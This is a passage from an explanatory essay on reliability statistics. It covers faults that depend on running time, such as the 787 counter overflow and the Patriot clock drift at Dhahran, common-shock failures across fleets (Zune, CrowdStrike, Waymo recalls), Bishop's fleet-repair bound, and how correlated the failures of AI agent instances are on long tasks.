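If the owners of 10,000 such units restart them every week, the fleet collects 1.68 million hours a week and passes three million before the end of the second week. After a year it has 87 million hours without a failure, and the 95% bound is about 3.4 failures per hundred million hours. Yet no unit has run for more than 168 hours at a time, which is less than 3% of the way to the overflow. Running one unit on a bench for 249 days, or just under 6,000 hours, would have revealed the fault.

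The 87 million hours are still good evidence about units restarted every week. The FAA's order relied on the same principle, since regular power-offs kept each run too short for the counter to cause harm. With a 120-day interval, an airline could miss one power-off and still have eight days to spare. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required new software for the control units, and airlines that installed it no longer had to keep switching the power off. By then the order affected 55 US-registered aircraft, up from 28 in 2015.

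### The Patriot at Dhahran

A fault that depends on running time can also build up gradually. *Patriot Missile Defense* (US General Accounting Office, 1992) describes a fatal case. The Patriot air-defence system counted the time since start-up in tenths of a second. To predict where an incoming missile would appear next, its computer converted this count into a real number with only 24 bits of precision. The conversion introduced a small error that grew in proportion to the running time, so the longer the system ran, the further from the target the radar searched.

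| Hours since start-up | Clock error, seconds | Shift of search area, metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target was outside the search area. The designers had expected the system to operate for only a few hours in one place, but in the Gulf War it stayed in fixed positions.

On 11 February 1991, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials thought this was unusual because they assumed other crews ran the system for less than eight hours at a time. They corrected the software but did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Four days later, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia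 had been running for over 100 hours when it failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

Counting failures in eight-hour runs would not have revealed the danger, however many batteries took part, because the target was still inside the search area at eight hours. The Israelis had attached recorders that measured the shift. Since the shift grew in proportion to time, a single reading of 20% at eight hours was enough to predict the critical 50% at 20 hours. Directly measuring something that accumulates during a run can reveal a problem long before the first failure. US commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The Army ran an endurance test afterwards to check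 that long running times caused no other trouble.

### Why pooled failures look random

An analyst who looks only at the dates of a fleet's failures may miss a fault like the 787's, even after many failures and even though every unit fails at exactly the same age. Under the *Palm–Khintchine theorem*, the combined failures of many independent units approach a Poisson process even if no single unit's failures look like one.

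*Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment* (Collins and Huzurbazar, 2014) traces the result to telephone engineers who wanted to predict the calls arriving at an exchange from thousands of subscribers. Conny Palm published the first proof in 1943, Aleksandr Khintchine gave a more rigorous one, and R. F. Drenick proved the equivalent for equipment in 1960. The units must be independent, each must contribute a negligible share of the failures, and a unit that has just failed must be very unlikely to fail again immediately. The pattern of failures must also be stationary, meaning it does not change over time. Under these conditions, nearly all the failures in a short period come from different units, and knowing when one unit failed does not help predict when another will. In Collins and Huzurbazar's simulations, ten components were enough for a good match in one case, though a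 more varied mixture needed more.

Suppose 10,000 units with the 787's counter are started at random times over many months. Each runs until it overflows, and its owner restarts it immediately. The fleet has about 40 failures a day, on average 36 minutes apart and with no visible pattern. Dividing failures by operating hours gives one failure per 5,965 hours, week after week. A unit restarted this morning cannot overflow in the next seven days, and one that has been on for 245 days is certain to. An analyst who assumed that every unit fails at the fleet's constant rate would give both a 2.8% chance of failing in that time.

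The theorem does justify some forecasts. The owners can expect about 280 failures next week and hire repair staff accordingly. Collins and Huzurbazar apply the theorem to the pipes of nuclear power plants. A plant may have more than 40 miles of piping with thousands of elements. The available data are good enough only to estimate each element's average failure rate, but that is sufficient for the system as a whole.

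It does not justify treating each unit as memoryless, and it does not apply if the units started together. If all 10,000 had gone into service on the same day, the fleet would have had no failures for 248 days and then 10,000 at once.

Even the fleet's total is only approximately Poisson. A combination is exactly Poisson only if every component is, as Deger, Helias and colleagues (2011) point out in *Effective neuronal refractoriness dominates the statistics of superimposed spike trains*. The memory can also reappear over longer periods, as Cho and Jiang (2009) found in *Fundamentals of the Backoff Process in 802.11* for the waiting times of devices that share a Wi-Fi network. The devices' combined traffic looks Poisson on ordinary timescales, but on coarse ones it shows long-lasting dependence. The fleet with the counters is an extreme case, with exactly 10,000 failures in every period of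 248.55 days, whereas a Poisson count would have a standard deviation of 100.

### Recording hours by length of run

The remedy is to keep the time since start-up in the data. For repairable equipment, engineers using the method in ReliaSoft's *Repairable Systems Analysis* record when each unit's observation starts and ends and the unit's age at every failure. They can then estimate the failure rate as a function of age. For a fault that a restart clears, the relevant age is the time since the last restart.

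Suppose the supplier of the 300 controllers does this for its three million clean hours. Customers restarted 270 of the controllers every week and another 27 every 1,000 hours. The remaining three ran for the full 10,000 hours without a restart.

| Hours since start-up | Hours recorded | 95% bound per million hours | Runs that reached the end of this range | Largest share of runs that could fail by then |
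|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 168 | 2,746,000 | 1.1 | 16,200 | 0.02% |
| 168 to 1,000 | 227,000 | 13 | 273 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 27,000 | 111 | 3 | 63% |
| Over 10,000 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

The original claim of one failure per million hours now narrowly fails even for the first week after a restart. The supplier can still make a useful claim at 1,000 hours, because 273 runs lasted that long. Three runs of 10,000 hours would have caught a counter that always overflows on day 248, but would have a one-in-eight chance of missing a fault that stops half of all long runs. The supplier should therefore claim nothing beyond about 1,000 hours.

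Long runs can also have fewer failures per hour than short ones. In ReliaSoft's worked example, three systems each operate for 2,000 hours and fail 34 times between them. Ten of the failures come in the first 100 hours of each system's operation, a rate of one per 30 hours, compared with one per 231 hours in the last 1,000. If an engineer had collected the same 6,000 hours by running 60 new systems for 100 hours each, they would probably have recorded about 200 failures. ReliaSoft warns against relying on the fitted curve outside the range of the data, and this applies to both earlier and later operating hours.

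Logs can also miss the failures that matter most here. An operator who notices a program slowing down may restart it before it stops, and a user may close a chat that is going badly. If the log records these runs as ending early without failure, longer runs look safer than they are.

### Ten-minute sessions and week-long tasks

For an AI agent, a run begins with an empty context and empty memory. If the agent loads notes from earlier sessions, the run in effect began with the first of those sessions.

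Suppose a model completes a million independent ten-minute sessions without a failure. The sessions total 167,000 hours, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per million sessions. A week contains 1,008 ten-minute periods, so at a constant rate no more than 0.3% of week-long tasks would fail. But if $H(t)$ grows as $t^{1.5}$, the same record is compatible with 9% of them failing, and if it grows as $t^2$, with 95%. More ten-minute sessions would lower all three figures but wouldn't show which one applies. Completing 299 week-long tasks without a failure would show directly, at 95% confidence, that at least 99% succeed. Those tasks would take about 50,000 hours, less than a third of the time the short sessions took.

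Researchers have studied how an agent's failure rate changes during a task. The research organisation METR tests agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long people take to do them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per human minute fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. On this model, an agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in METR's data, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would have an 80% chance of success on 19-minute tasks, reasonably close to METR's estimate of 15 minutes, and a 99% chance only on 51-second tasks.

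Newer models can complete much longer tasks, and in 2026 Ord concluded that their failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the data behind this conclusion cannot establish it. METR records whether an agent finished each task, and each task has only one length. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the pooled failure rate falls for the same reason it did for Proschan's air conditioners. The same curve could even come from agents whose failure rate rises within every task.

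Zhao therefore tested models on a task in which every step can be checked. The model gets a starting number and two lists, and at each step it multiplies the current number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. A 24-step task is exactly the first half of a 48-step one. In the first experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the 24-step task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the 48-step task. In a repeat with different settings, its failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short task and 13.4% in the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had an even larger drop in accuracy between 48 and 96 steps.

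Failures also became more frequent later in the run. If the failure rate were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the actual chance of getting all 48 right was lower by an average of 50 percentage points.

The experiment used small models doing arithmetic, and nobody knows how far the result applies to agents at work. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt, which a week-long task may or may not resemble. Zhao also reanalysed METR's repeated attempts at the same tasks and found signs of a rising failure rate for several leading models. But that interpretation assumes the start of a long task is no harder than a short task, and in the arithmetic experiment the start was harder.

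A 787 control unit behaves the same in its first ten minutes whether it will run for a day or a year, so its short runs are good evidence about at least the start of long ones. An agent assigned a week's work has different instructions from the beginning, and possibly far more material to read, which makes agents' hours even harder to pool. The agent's operator should record the length of the assigned task as well as the time elapsed, and check at fixed points whether the work is still correct.

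The operator can also break the work up, much as the FAA did with the 787's power. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate fell back to the level of a short task. But someone had to know the correct result of step 24. The record of the million ten-minute sessions applies to a week of such sessions only if someone checks each result before the next session builds on it.

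## A fault that every copy shares

The fifth premise, that a failure rate per copy answers the question at hand, may not hold for someone responsible for a whole fleet, because the rate does not show how many copies might fail on the same day.

Suppose two fleets each have a million copies, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day. In the first fleet, the copies fail independently. In the second, they all respond to the same trigger, so on any day either every copy fails or none does.

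| | Independent failures | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of any failure on a given day | 63% | 0.0001% |
| Chance of three years without a failure | effectively zero | 99.9% |

With ten spares, the owner of the first fleet could expect to run out about once in 270,000 years. In the second fleet, ten spares would make no difference on the only day that anything failed. The two fleets would do the same harm in the long run only if the harm from each failure simply added up, and it rarely does. When one cash machine is out of order, people walk to the next one. An insurer can pay one claim a day out of premiums but may not survive a million claims at once, which is one of insurers' worries about AI.

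The bottom row of the table matters most for pooling. Three clean years almost rule out the first fleet, but the second fleet would nearly always have them.

### Counting days instead of copies

A *common shock* is an event in the world that reaches all copies at once, such as a particular date, a blackout or a bad update. Suppose that shocks arrive at a constant rate of $\mu$ per day and that each one makes every copy fail. Each copy also fails on its own at a rate of $\lambda_0$ per day. If $N$ copies run for $D$ days, the expected number of separate failures is $N\lambda_0 D$, but the expected number of shocks is only $\mu D$, because running more copies does not make a blackout more likely. The chance of a clean record is

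$$e^{-(N\lambda_0 + \mu)D}$$

Setting this to 5% gives the 95% bound:

$$N\lambda_0 + \mu \le \frac{3}{D}$$

Therefore, $\lambda_0$ is at most $3/(ND)$ and $\mu$ is at most $3/D$. Adding copies lowers only the first limit. After three clean years, we can conclude only that shocks occur less than about once a year, whether the fleet has one copy or a million.

This also affects the customer with a single controller. A copy's total failure rate is $\lambda_0 + \mu$, and the highest total that fits the record is $3/D$, which occurs when all the risk comes from shocks. One copy running alone for $D$ days without failure would have given the same limit. Unless somebody can rule out shocks on other grounds, the other 999,999 copies do not lower the limit on even one copy's failure rate. The supplier's 300 controllers each ran for 10,000 hours, or 417 days. Their record supports a rate of less than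 one failure per million hours for faults that strike one controller at a time, but it allows as many as 300 shocks per million hours, or 2.6 a year.

The bound falls slowly. It takes 30 clean years to show that shocks come less than once a decade, and 300 to show that they come less than once a century. By Littlewood and Wright's prediction formula with a flat prior, a fleet with three clean years has a 75% chance of a clean fourth year.

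A fleet can sometimes collect more than one year of this evidence per calendar year. If its copies work in ten cities with separate electricity grids, and blackouts strike one city at a time, three years provide 30 city-years. The bound is then one blackout failure per city per decade. As with the effective sample size, this bound depends on the number of separately exposed groups, not on how many copies each group contains. If the shocks come from software updates, the evidence is better counted in updates. A fleet that has received weekly updates for three years without trouble has 156 clean updates, so the chance that the next one is bad is at most 1.9%. At 52 updates a year, the bound is again about one bad update a year.

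### Beta and alpha factors

Engineers have had to deal with shared failures for as long as they have installed backup equipment. Their simplest tool, which nuclear engineers introduced in the 1970s, is the *beta-factor model*. It divides a component's failure rate $\lambda$ into a part that affects only that component and a part that affects every component in its group:

$$\lambda = (1-\beta)\lambda + \beta\lambda$$

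Suppose that two backup pumps each fail on one demand in 1,000, and that $\beta$ is 5%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one demand in a million. In the beta-factor model, the chance is

$$\bigl((1-\beta)\times 0.001\bigr)^2 + \beta\times 0.001 \approx 0.000051$$

or about 51 in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the second term, so adding a third pump hardly helps.

The value of $\beta$ usually comes from a checklist or from experience with similar equipment. Under Part 6 of IEC 61508, assessors award points for factors such as physical separation, differences in design and staff training, then convert the score into a $\beta$ of between 0.5% and 5% for control logic, or between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. That method is for hardware failures, and a software fault does not have a fixed $\beta$. Its $\beta$ is 100% if every copy receives the same triggering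 input and close to zero if the copies receive independent inputs.

A fleet's own record does not constrain $\beta$ much either. If a million copies have run for three years with one separate failure a day and no common shock, their separate failure rate is about one per million copy-days. Shocks could still be arriving about once a year, which would make each copy fail 2,700 times as often from shocks as from its own faults. The record is therefore consistent with any $\beta$ from zero to more than 99.9%.

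The beta-factor model allows only two outcomes, one failure or a total failure. The *alpha-factor model* also covers those in between. In a group of $m$ components, $\alpha_k$ is the share of failure events in which exactly $k$ of them fail. With $n_k$ such events on record, the estimate is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{n_1 + n_2 + \cdots + n_m}$$

Ma, Schroeder and Smith (2018), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, describe where the US nuclear industry gets its values for these factors. Idaho National Laboratory and the US nuclear regulator keep a database of shared failures reported by power plants. In one entry, a blown fuse stopped two of four pumps. In another, debris driven by high wind affected three of six water-intake screens. In a third, a design error left all four drain valves in a set unable to close.

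Analysts often have to decide how far a failure was shared. When two emergency generators failed because of faulty relays, they recorded 1.8 single failures and 0.1 of a double failure. Two analysts review every event, then a risk analyst and outside experts check it, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the coding still depends on judgement.

In the generic values published in 2007 and reprinted in later reports up to 2015, both components fail in 2.6% of failure events in a group of two. Each of these events counts as a failure of both components, so they make up about 5% of either component's failures, equivalent to a $\beta$ of 5%. In a group of eight, all eight fail in about one event in 8,000. In 2018 the software for these calculations still used the 2005 values, which are higher, at 4.1% for the pair and about one in 7,000 for the group of eight. The oldest values, from data for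 1980 to 1995, were 4.7% and 0.9%. Between those and the 2007 values, the figure for the group of eight fell by a factor of more than 70, while the figure for the pair fell by less than half. Shared failures became much rarer over those years, but analysts also changed how they scale up events from small groups to larger ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

The database's groups have at most 16 components. The data don't justify extrapolating to a million copies of a program, and the trend in the values would mislead anyone who tried. Copies of a program that share a clock can all stop at the same moment, such as midnight, whereas pumps wear out at different times.

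### Triggers that reached every copy at once

On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's Zune 30 music players froze around the world. The clock software converted a count of days into a date by subtracting one year at a time. In a leap year, it subtracted 366 days only if more than 366 were left. On the last day of 2008, the days left numbered 366, so the software subtracted nothing and repeated the check indefinitely. Owners had to let the battery run down and wait for 1 January.

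The player had been on sale since November 2006, and 2008 was its first leap year. A million players running throughout would have accumulated about 777 million player-days without this failure, giving a pooled upper bound of 4 failures per billion player-days. The fault's actual rate, one failure per player every four years, is nearly 180,000 times as high. The calendar-time bound of 1.4 shocks a year was correct but not very useful. Anyone with one player could have found the fault in minutes by setting its clock forward. Airlines can restart the 787's units at different times so that their counters don't overflow together, but this fault depended on the date, which is the same for every player.

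Like a date, an update can reach almost every machine in a fleet. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security software watches computers for intrusions, sent out a new configuration file for Windows machines. The file made the software look up a 21st item in a list that had only 20, and the invalid memory access crashed Windows. Earlier files of the same kind had worked since March because none of them needed the 21st item. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed an estimated 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft, or less than 1% of all Windows machines.

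Suppose for simplicity that all 8.5 million machines had run the software for exactly a year before the update without a crash of this kind. Their 75 billion failure-free hours would have given a pooled upper bound of 4 failures per 100 billion hours. The update would then have brought the total to 8.5 million failures in about 75 billion hours, or about 11 per 100,000 hours. In just over an hour, the estimated rate per machine would have risen to nearly three million times the previous upper bound. In calendar time, the fleet would have gone from no shocks in a year, which is consistent with a rate of up to three a year, to one.

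A shock can also stall copies that are all working as designed. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the following afternoon.

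The procedure had worked in smaller outages, when few cars needed help at once, but that was poor evidence that it would work in a large one. In an invented example, 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute, so together they can handle 1,200 an hour. On an ordinary day, 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, or 500 times an hour in total, and hardly ever wait. In a blackout, each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. The workers can reach each car only once every 50 minutes, so a car drives for ten minutes and waits for 40, and four-fifths of the fleet is stopped at any moment. A test with a single car at a dark signal would have shown a delay of only one minute.

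Waymo had more than 100 million miles of driverless experience when this happened, and the 7,000 crossings are good evidence that a car can handle a dark signal. But they count as only one observation of how the fleet copes with a large blackout. The cause is not entirely settled. Experts quoted by Axios suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote workers. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such a jam may be difficult to clear for a company that treats each car as independent. Under either explanation, what one car could do depended on what the other 999 were doing.

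For a trigger that somebody has thought of, waiting is not the only way to get evidence. The shock rate is a sum over triggers,

$$\mu = \sum_j r_j s_j$$

where $r_j$ is how often trigger $j$ occurs and $s_j$ is the chance that it brings the fleet down. A city's power records go back much further than its robotaxis, so they can supply $r_j$. Drills can limit $s_j$, and Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster exercises. If a blackout of this size comes once in ten years and a fleet gets through 29 realistic simulated ones, $s_j$ is below 10% at 95% confidence. Blackouts would then bring the fleet down less than once a century, which would have taken 300 years to show by waiting. The drills have to vary as much as real blackouts do, and they say nothing about triggers that nobody has imagined. For those, the calendar-time bound still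 applies.

### One fault, a few cars at a time

More often, every copy has a fault but only a few meet its trigger on any one day. Waymo submitted *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, in June and amended it in July. The report covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive into freeway construction zones at speed. It lists the defect as present in 100% of them but gives dates for only 13 events. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars drove past signs closing the ramps. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

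Twelve of the 13 events therefore happened on two days. Presumably several cars came to the same roadworks and made the same mistake. Counting the events as 13 independent failures would overstate how varied the evidence is, since they may come from as few as three sites.

In November 2026 Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists 4,488 vehicles for each, apparently the whole driverless fleet. One recall again concerned closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

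Waymo had already recalled most or all of its fleet for other faults. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) describes a recall involving stopped school buses, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) describes one involving flooded roads.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the software could do |
|---|---|---|
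| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drive past stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drive onto a flooded road |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Enter freeway construction zones at speed |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter and continue in closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Respond wrongly to people directing traffic |

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That may well be true, and these recalls do not contradict it, because a crash rate is an average over all driving. But the recalls show that a fleet with a good average can still have several faults that every car shares. So far, nothing has triggered one of these faults across the whole fleet in one afternoon. The flood fault is the most obvious candidate, at least within one city, because heavy rain can flood many roads at once.

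### One repair for the whole fleet

Shared faults also have an advantage, because when one copy of a program fails, engineers can find the fault and remove it from every copy, whereas replacing a worn bearing in one pump does nothing for the others. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, used this advantage to argue that the expected number of accidents over a fleet's whole life can be small even if nobody can show that the software is very reliable.

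Bishop started from the observation that aircraft software performs much better than tests can demonstrate. Realistic testing can demonstrate a dangerous failure rate only as low as perhaps one in 10,000 hours. If each airliner had 100 critical systems failing at that rate, and each failure were catastrophic, the world's airliners would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of accidents, from all causes, was around 40.

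The argument begins with a single fault. Each time it causes a failure somewhere in the fleet, engineers diagnose it with probability $p_{\text{diag}}$ and then repair it correctly with probability $p_{\text{repair}}$. The chance of a successful fix after any one failure is $p_{\text{fix}} = p_{\text{diag}}\,p_{\text{repair}}$. The fault therefore causes $1/p_{\text{fix}}$ failures on average before it is gone, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. For $N$ dangerous faults, the expected number of failures is at most $N/p_{\text{fix}}$. If a failure leads to an accident with probability $p_{\text{acc}}$, because pilots or backup systems usually cope, then the expected number of accidents over the fleet's life is

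$$n_{\text{acc}} \le \frac{N\,p_{\text{acc}}}{p_{\text{fix}}}$$

Neither the failure rate nor the number of copies appears in this formula. A fault that is triggered more often, or that more copies carry, causes failures sooner, and engineers remove it sooner. The mix of inputs, which undermines many pooled records, doesn't affect the bound either. The bound also covers mistakes in the specification, as long as $N$ includes them.

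Bishop's aviation example has one dangerous fault. Each failure has a one in ten chance of leading engineers to fix the fault and a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident. The expected totals over the fleet's lifetime are then ten failures and 0.01 accidents. This assumes that no copy fails while engineers are working on the fix, for example because airlines have grounded the fleet.

If the fleet keeps flying while each fix is prepared, more failures occur. Let $\tau(t)$ be the fleet's total operating hours by time $t$, and let $t'$ be the time at which it would have had $N/p_{\text{fix}}$ failures at a failure rate of $\lambda$. If each fix is delayed by $\Delta$ and the fleet never shrinks, the expected number of failures is at most $\lambda\tau(t'+\Delta)$. In the example, $\lambda$ is one failure per 10,000 hours, the manufacturer sells ten units a month, and each operates 60% of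 the time. A three-month delay raises the bound to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents.

Bishop divides this by 16 million operating hours over five years and gets 1.3 accidents per billion hours, close to aviation's target of one. But the growth formula in the paper gives only 7.9 million hours for those five years, which makes the rate 2.6 per billion hours. Even an immediate fix would leave it at 1.3, so the example misses the target. A rate of 2.6 is still about 38 times lower than the 100 per billion hours expected if nobody fixed anything.

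In this model, lowering the program's initial failure rate a hundredfold, from one in 1,000 hours to one in 100,000, reduces the expected accidents only from 0.058 to 0.013. In *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, a 2016 message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop reduced the argument to three conditions: some fallback prevents disaster, the software has few dangerous faults, and engineers probably fix those they find.

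The bound is an average over the fleet's life, and early users face a higher risk than that average. In the example, the first aircraft have an accident rate of 100 per billion hours, a hundred times the target. Bishop accepted that regulators did not allow this kind of argument and suggested using it instead to support a claim that the critical code has no dangerous faults. Even if that claim were wrong, there would be a 98% chance that the software never caused an accident.

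### When repair comes too late

The fleet in Bishop's example is small, with only 600 units after five years. For a fleet of constant size $M$ running continuously, the bound with delayed repair becomes

$$\frac{N}{p_{\text{fix}}} + \lambda M \Delta$$

failures, so fleet size matters again as soon as repair takes time. The next table keeps Bishop's probabilities and failure rate and shows the bound on expected accidents.

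| Copies running | Fix at once | Fix takes one day | Fix takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 2.4 | 219 |

A common shock is worse because all copies fail before anyone can see the first failure and repair the fault. If a trigger struck every unit in use at the end of Bishop's five years, each occurrence would cause 360 failures instead of one, and the expected number of accidents would rise from 0.01 to 3.6. That probably overstates the danger, since engineers are much more likely to diagnose a fault that stops every unit at once. If they always fixed it after the first occurrence, the expected number would be 0.36, still 36 times the original.

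The probability $p_{\text{acc}}$ may not stay at one in 1,000 either. That figure holds only if the fallback is available whenever a copy needs it. Each aircraft has its own pilots, but San Francisco's robotaxis shared one pool of remote workers, and the blackout exhausted it. A shock can also disable the means of repair. After CrowdStrike's file crashed machines, many kept crashing on restart before they could download the corrected version, so somebody had to go to each one and delete the file by hand.

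Repairs also fail, sometimes repeatedly, as with Waymo's attempts to keep its cars out of closed lanes. After the Phoenix events in April 2026, the company kept its cars off freeways until it had improved their response to closures. The Bay Area events followed in May. By 29 June, every driverless car had new software that better recognised construction zones. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), at least eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo sent out another update on 6 November, but three cars did so again on 9 November. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips across the country. In late November, it was still working on a remedy.

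That makes 24 events and three attempted fixes. Outsiders can't tell whether one fault survived each repair or several faults have the same effect, but Bishop's formula depends only on the ratio $N/p_{\text{fix}}$, which may well be above 20 for this kind of mistake. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn events. Even if those events were independent, they would show only that $p_{\text{acc}}$ is below 24%.

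The school-bus fault followed a similar course. Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. A year later, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA began to review whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it.

An update can also create the next shared fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* limits the school-bus recall to software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the one before 5 November. Earlier versions were apparently sound, which suggests that the August release gave the fault to the whole fleet. Bishop's model assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, but it is easy to extend. If each repair adds a new dangerous fault with probability $q$, a failure removes $p_{\text{diag}}(p_{\text{repair}} - q)$ faults on average, and the expected number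 of failures becomes

$$\frac{N}{p_{\text{diag}}\,(p_{\text{repair}} - q)}$$

In Bishop's figures, nearly every repair works once engineers have a diagnosis, so a $q$ of 5% raises the ten failures only to 10.5. If half of all repairs work and a quarter add a fault, there are 40 failures instead of 20. If repairs add faults as fast as they remove them, the number of failures has no bound.

Most fleets also receive updates that add new functions, so $N$ keeps growing. If new releases introduce two dangerous faults a year and each failure has a one in ten chance of leading engineers to fix the fault, the fleet will eventually settle at about 20 failures a year. Bishop's limit on the total number of accidents over a lifetime then becomes a limit on the number per year.

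Operators usually guard against a bad update by installing it on a few copies first. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. But installing a repair in stages leaves the old fault in the remaining copies for longer, which adds to the delay $\Delta$. The operator can avoid this tradeoff by suspending the affected function, if the fleet can manage without it for a while. In June, Waymo took 13 days to install its construction-zone update across the fleet, and for the first nine days no car drove on a freeway without a human driver.

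## How alike the failures of one AI model's instances are

Instances of an AI model are less predictable than copies of an ordinary program. The model picks its words partly at random, so one instance may succeed where another with the same prompt fails. Most instances also have different prompts, because each has its own task and often its own instructions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to small changes in wording among the weaknesses of agents built on language models. Instances can also read one another's work through shared code, files or messages.

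Random output and separate tasks should make instances' failures less alike, while reading one another's work should make them more alike. Randomness makes less difference than one might expect. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that one agent, attempting each of 150 tasks eight times, succeeded in 68% of runs. If every run had had a 68% chance of success, the agent would have solved about seven tasks all eight times and every task at least once. Instead, it solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never, which implies a correlation of at least about 0.6 between the outcomes of two runs at the same task.

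Leading agents vary only slightly more. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, the two best agents (one using a GPT model, the other Claude) each attempted 20 problems three times. Later attempts succeeded in 34 of 40 cases when the first had succeeded, and in 12 of 40 when it had failed. This gives a correlation of about 0.56 between the first attempt and a later one.

### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

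In a prediction market, traders buy shares in the answer they believe, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The method works best if the traders' errors are independent and cancel out. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when all the traders are instances of one model.

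Ten instances of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, traded on 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. The instances traded in random order for three rounds. Each saw the current price and bet on an answer only if its stated confidence in that answer was higher than the price. Each started with $100 and kept its gains and losses from one question to the next, so the more accurate instances could place larger bets.

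The researchers recorded which questions each agent got right or wrong and correlated these records between pairs of agents. They also ran agents separately, with no market, on four small models. Two runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.679, ranging from 0.588 for Llama to 0.833 for Mistral. Inside the market, the correlation between Llama agents was 0.696, so most of the similarity existed before any agent saw a price.

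The effective-sample formula confirms the headline figure:

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.679} \approx 1.4$$

Adding more agents would hardly help, because the effective size can never exceed 1/0.679, or about 1.5. Markets with 5 to 40 agents had effective sizes between 1.41 and 1.48. They chose the right answer 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70% of the time.

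Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, made the agents less alike. The correlation fell from 0.85 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.54 at 1.0 and 0.21 at 1.5, but accuracy had dropped to 62% at 1.5. Giving each agent a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

Part of the likeness comes from training. Developers commonly train a model on pairs of answers to make it favour the preferred one. After this step, the correlation for the open model Tulu 3 rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger. The evidence comes from small models and two-answer questions, and Begin and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of common misconceptions may exaggerate the correlation.

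### Instances with different tasks

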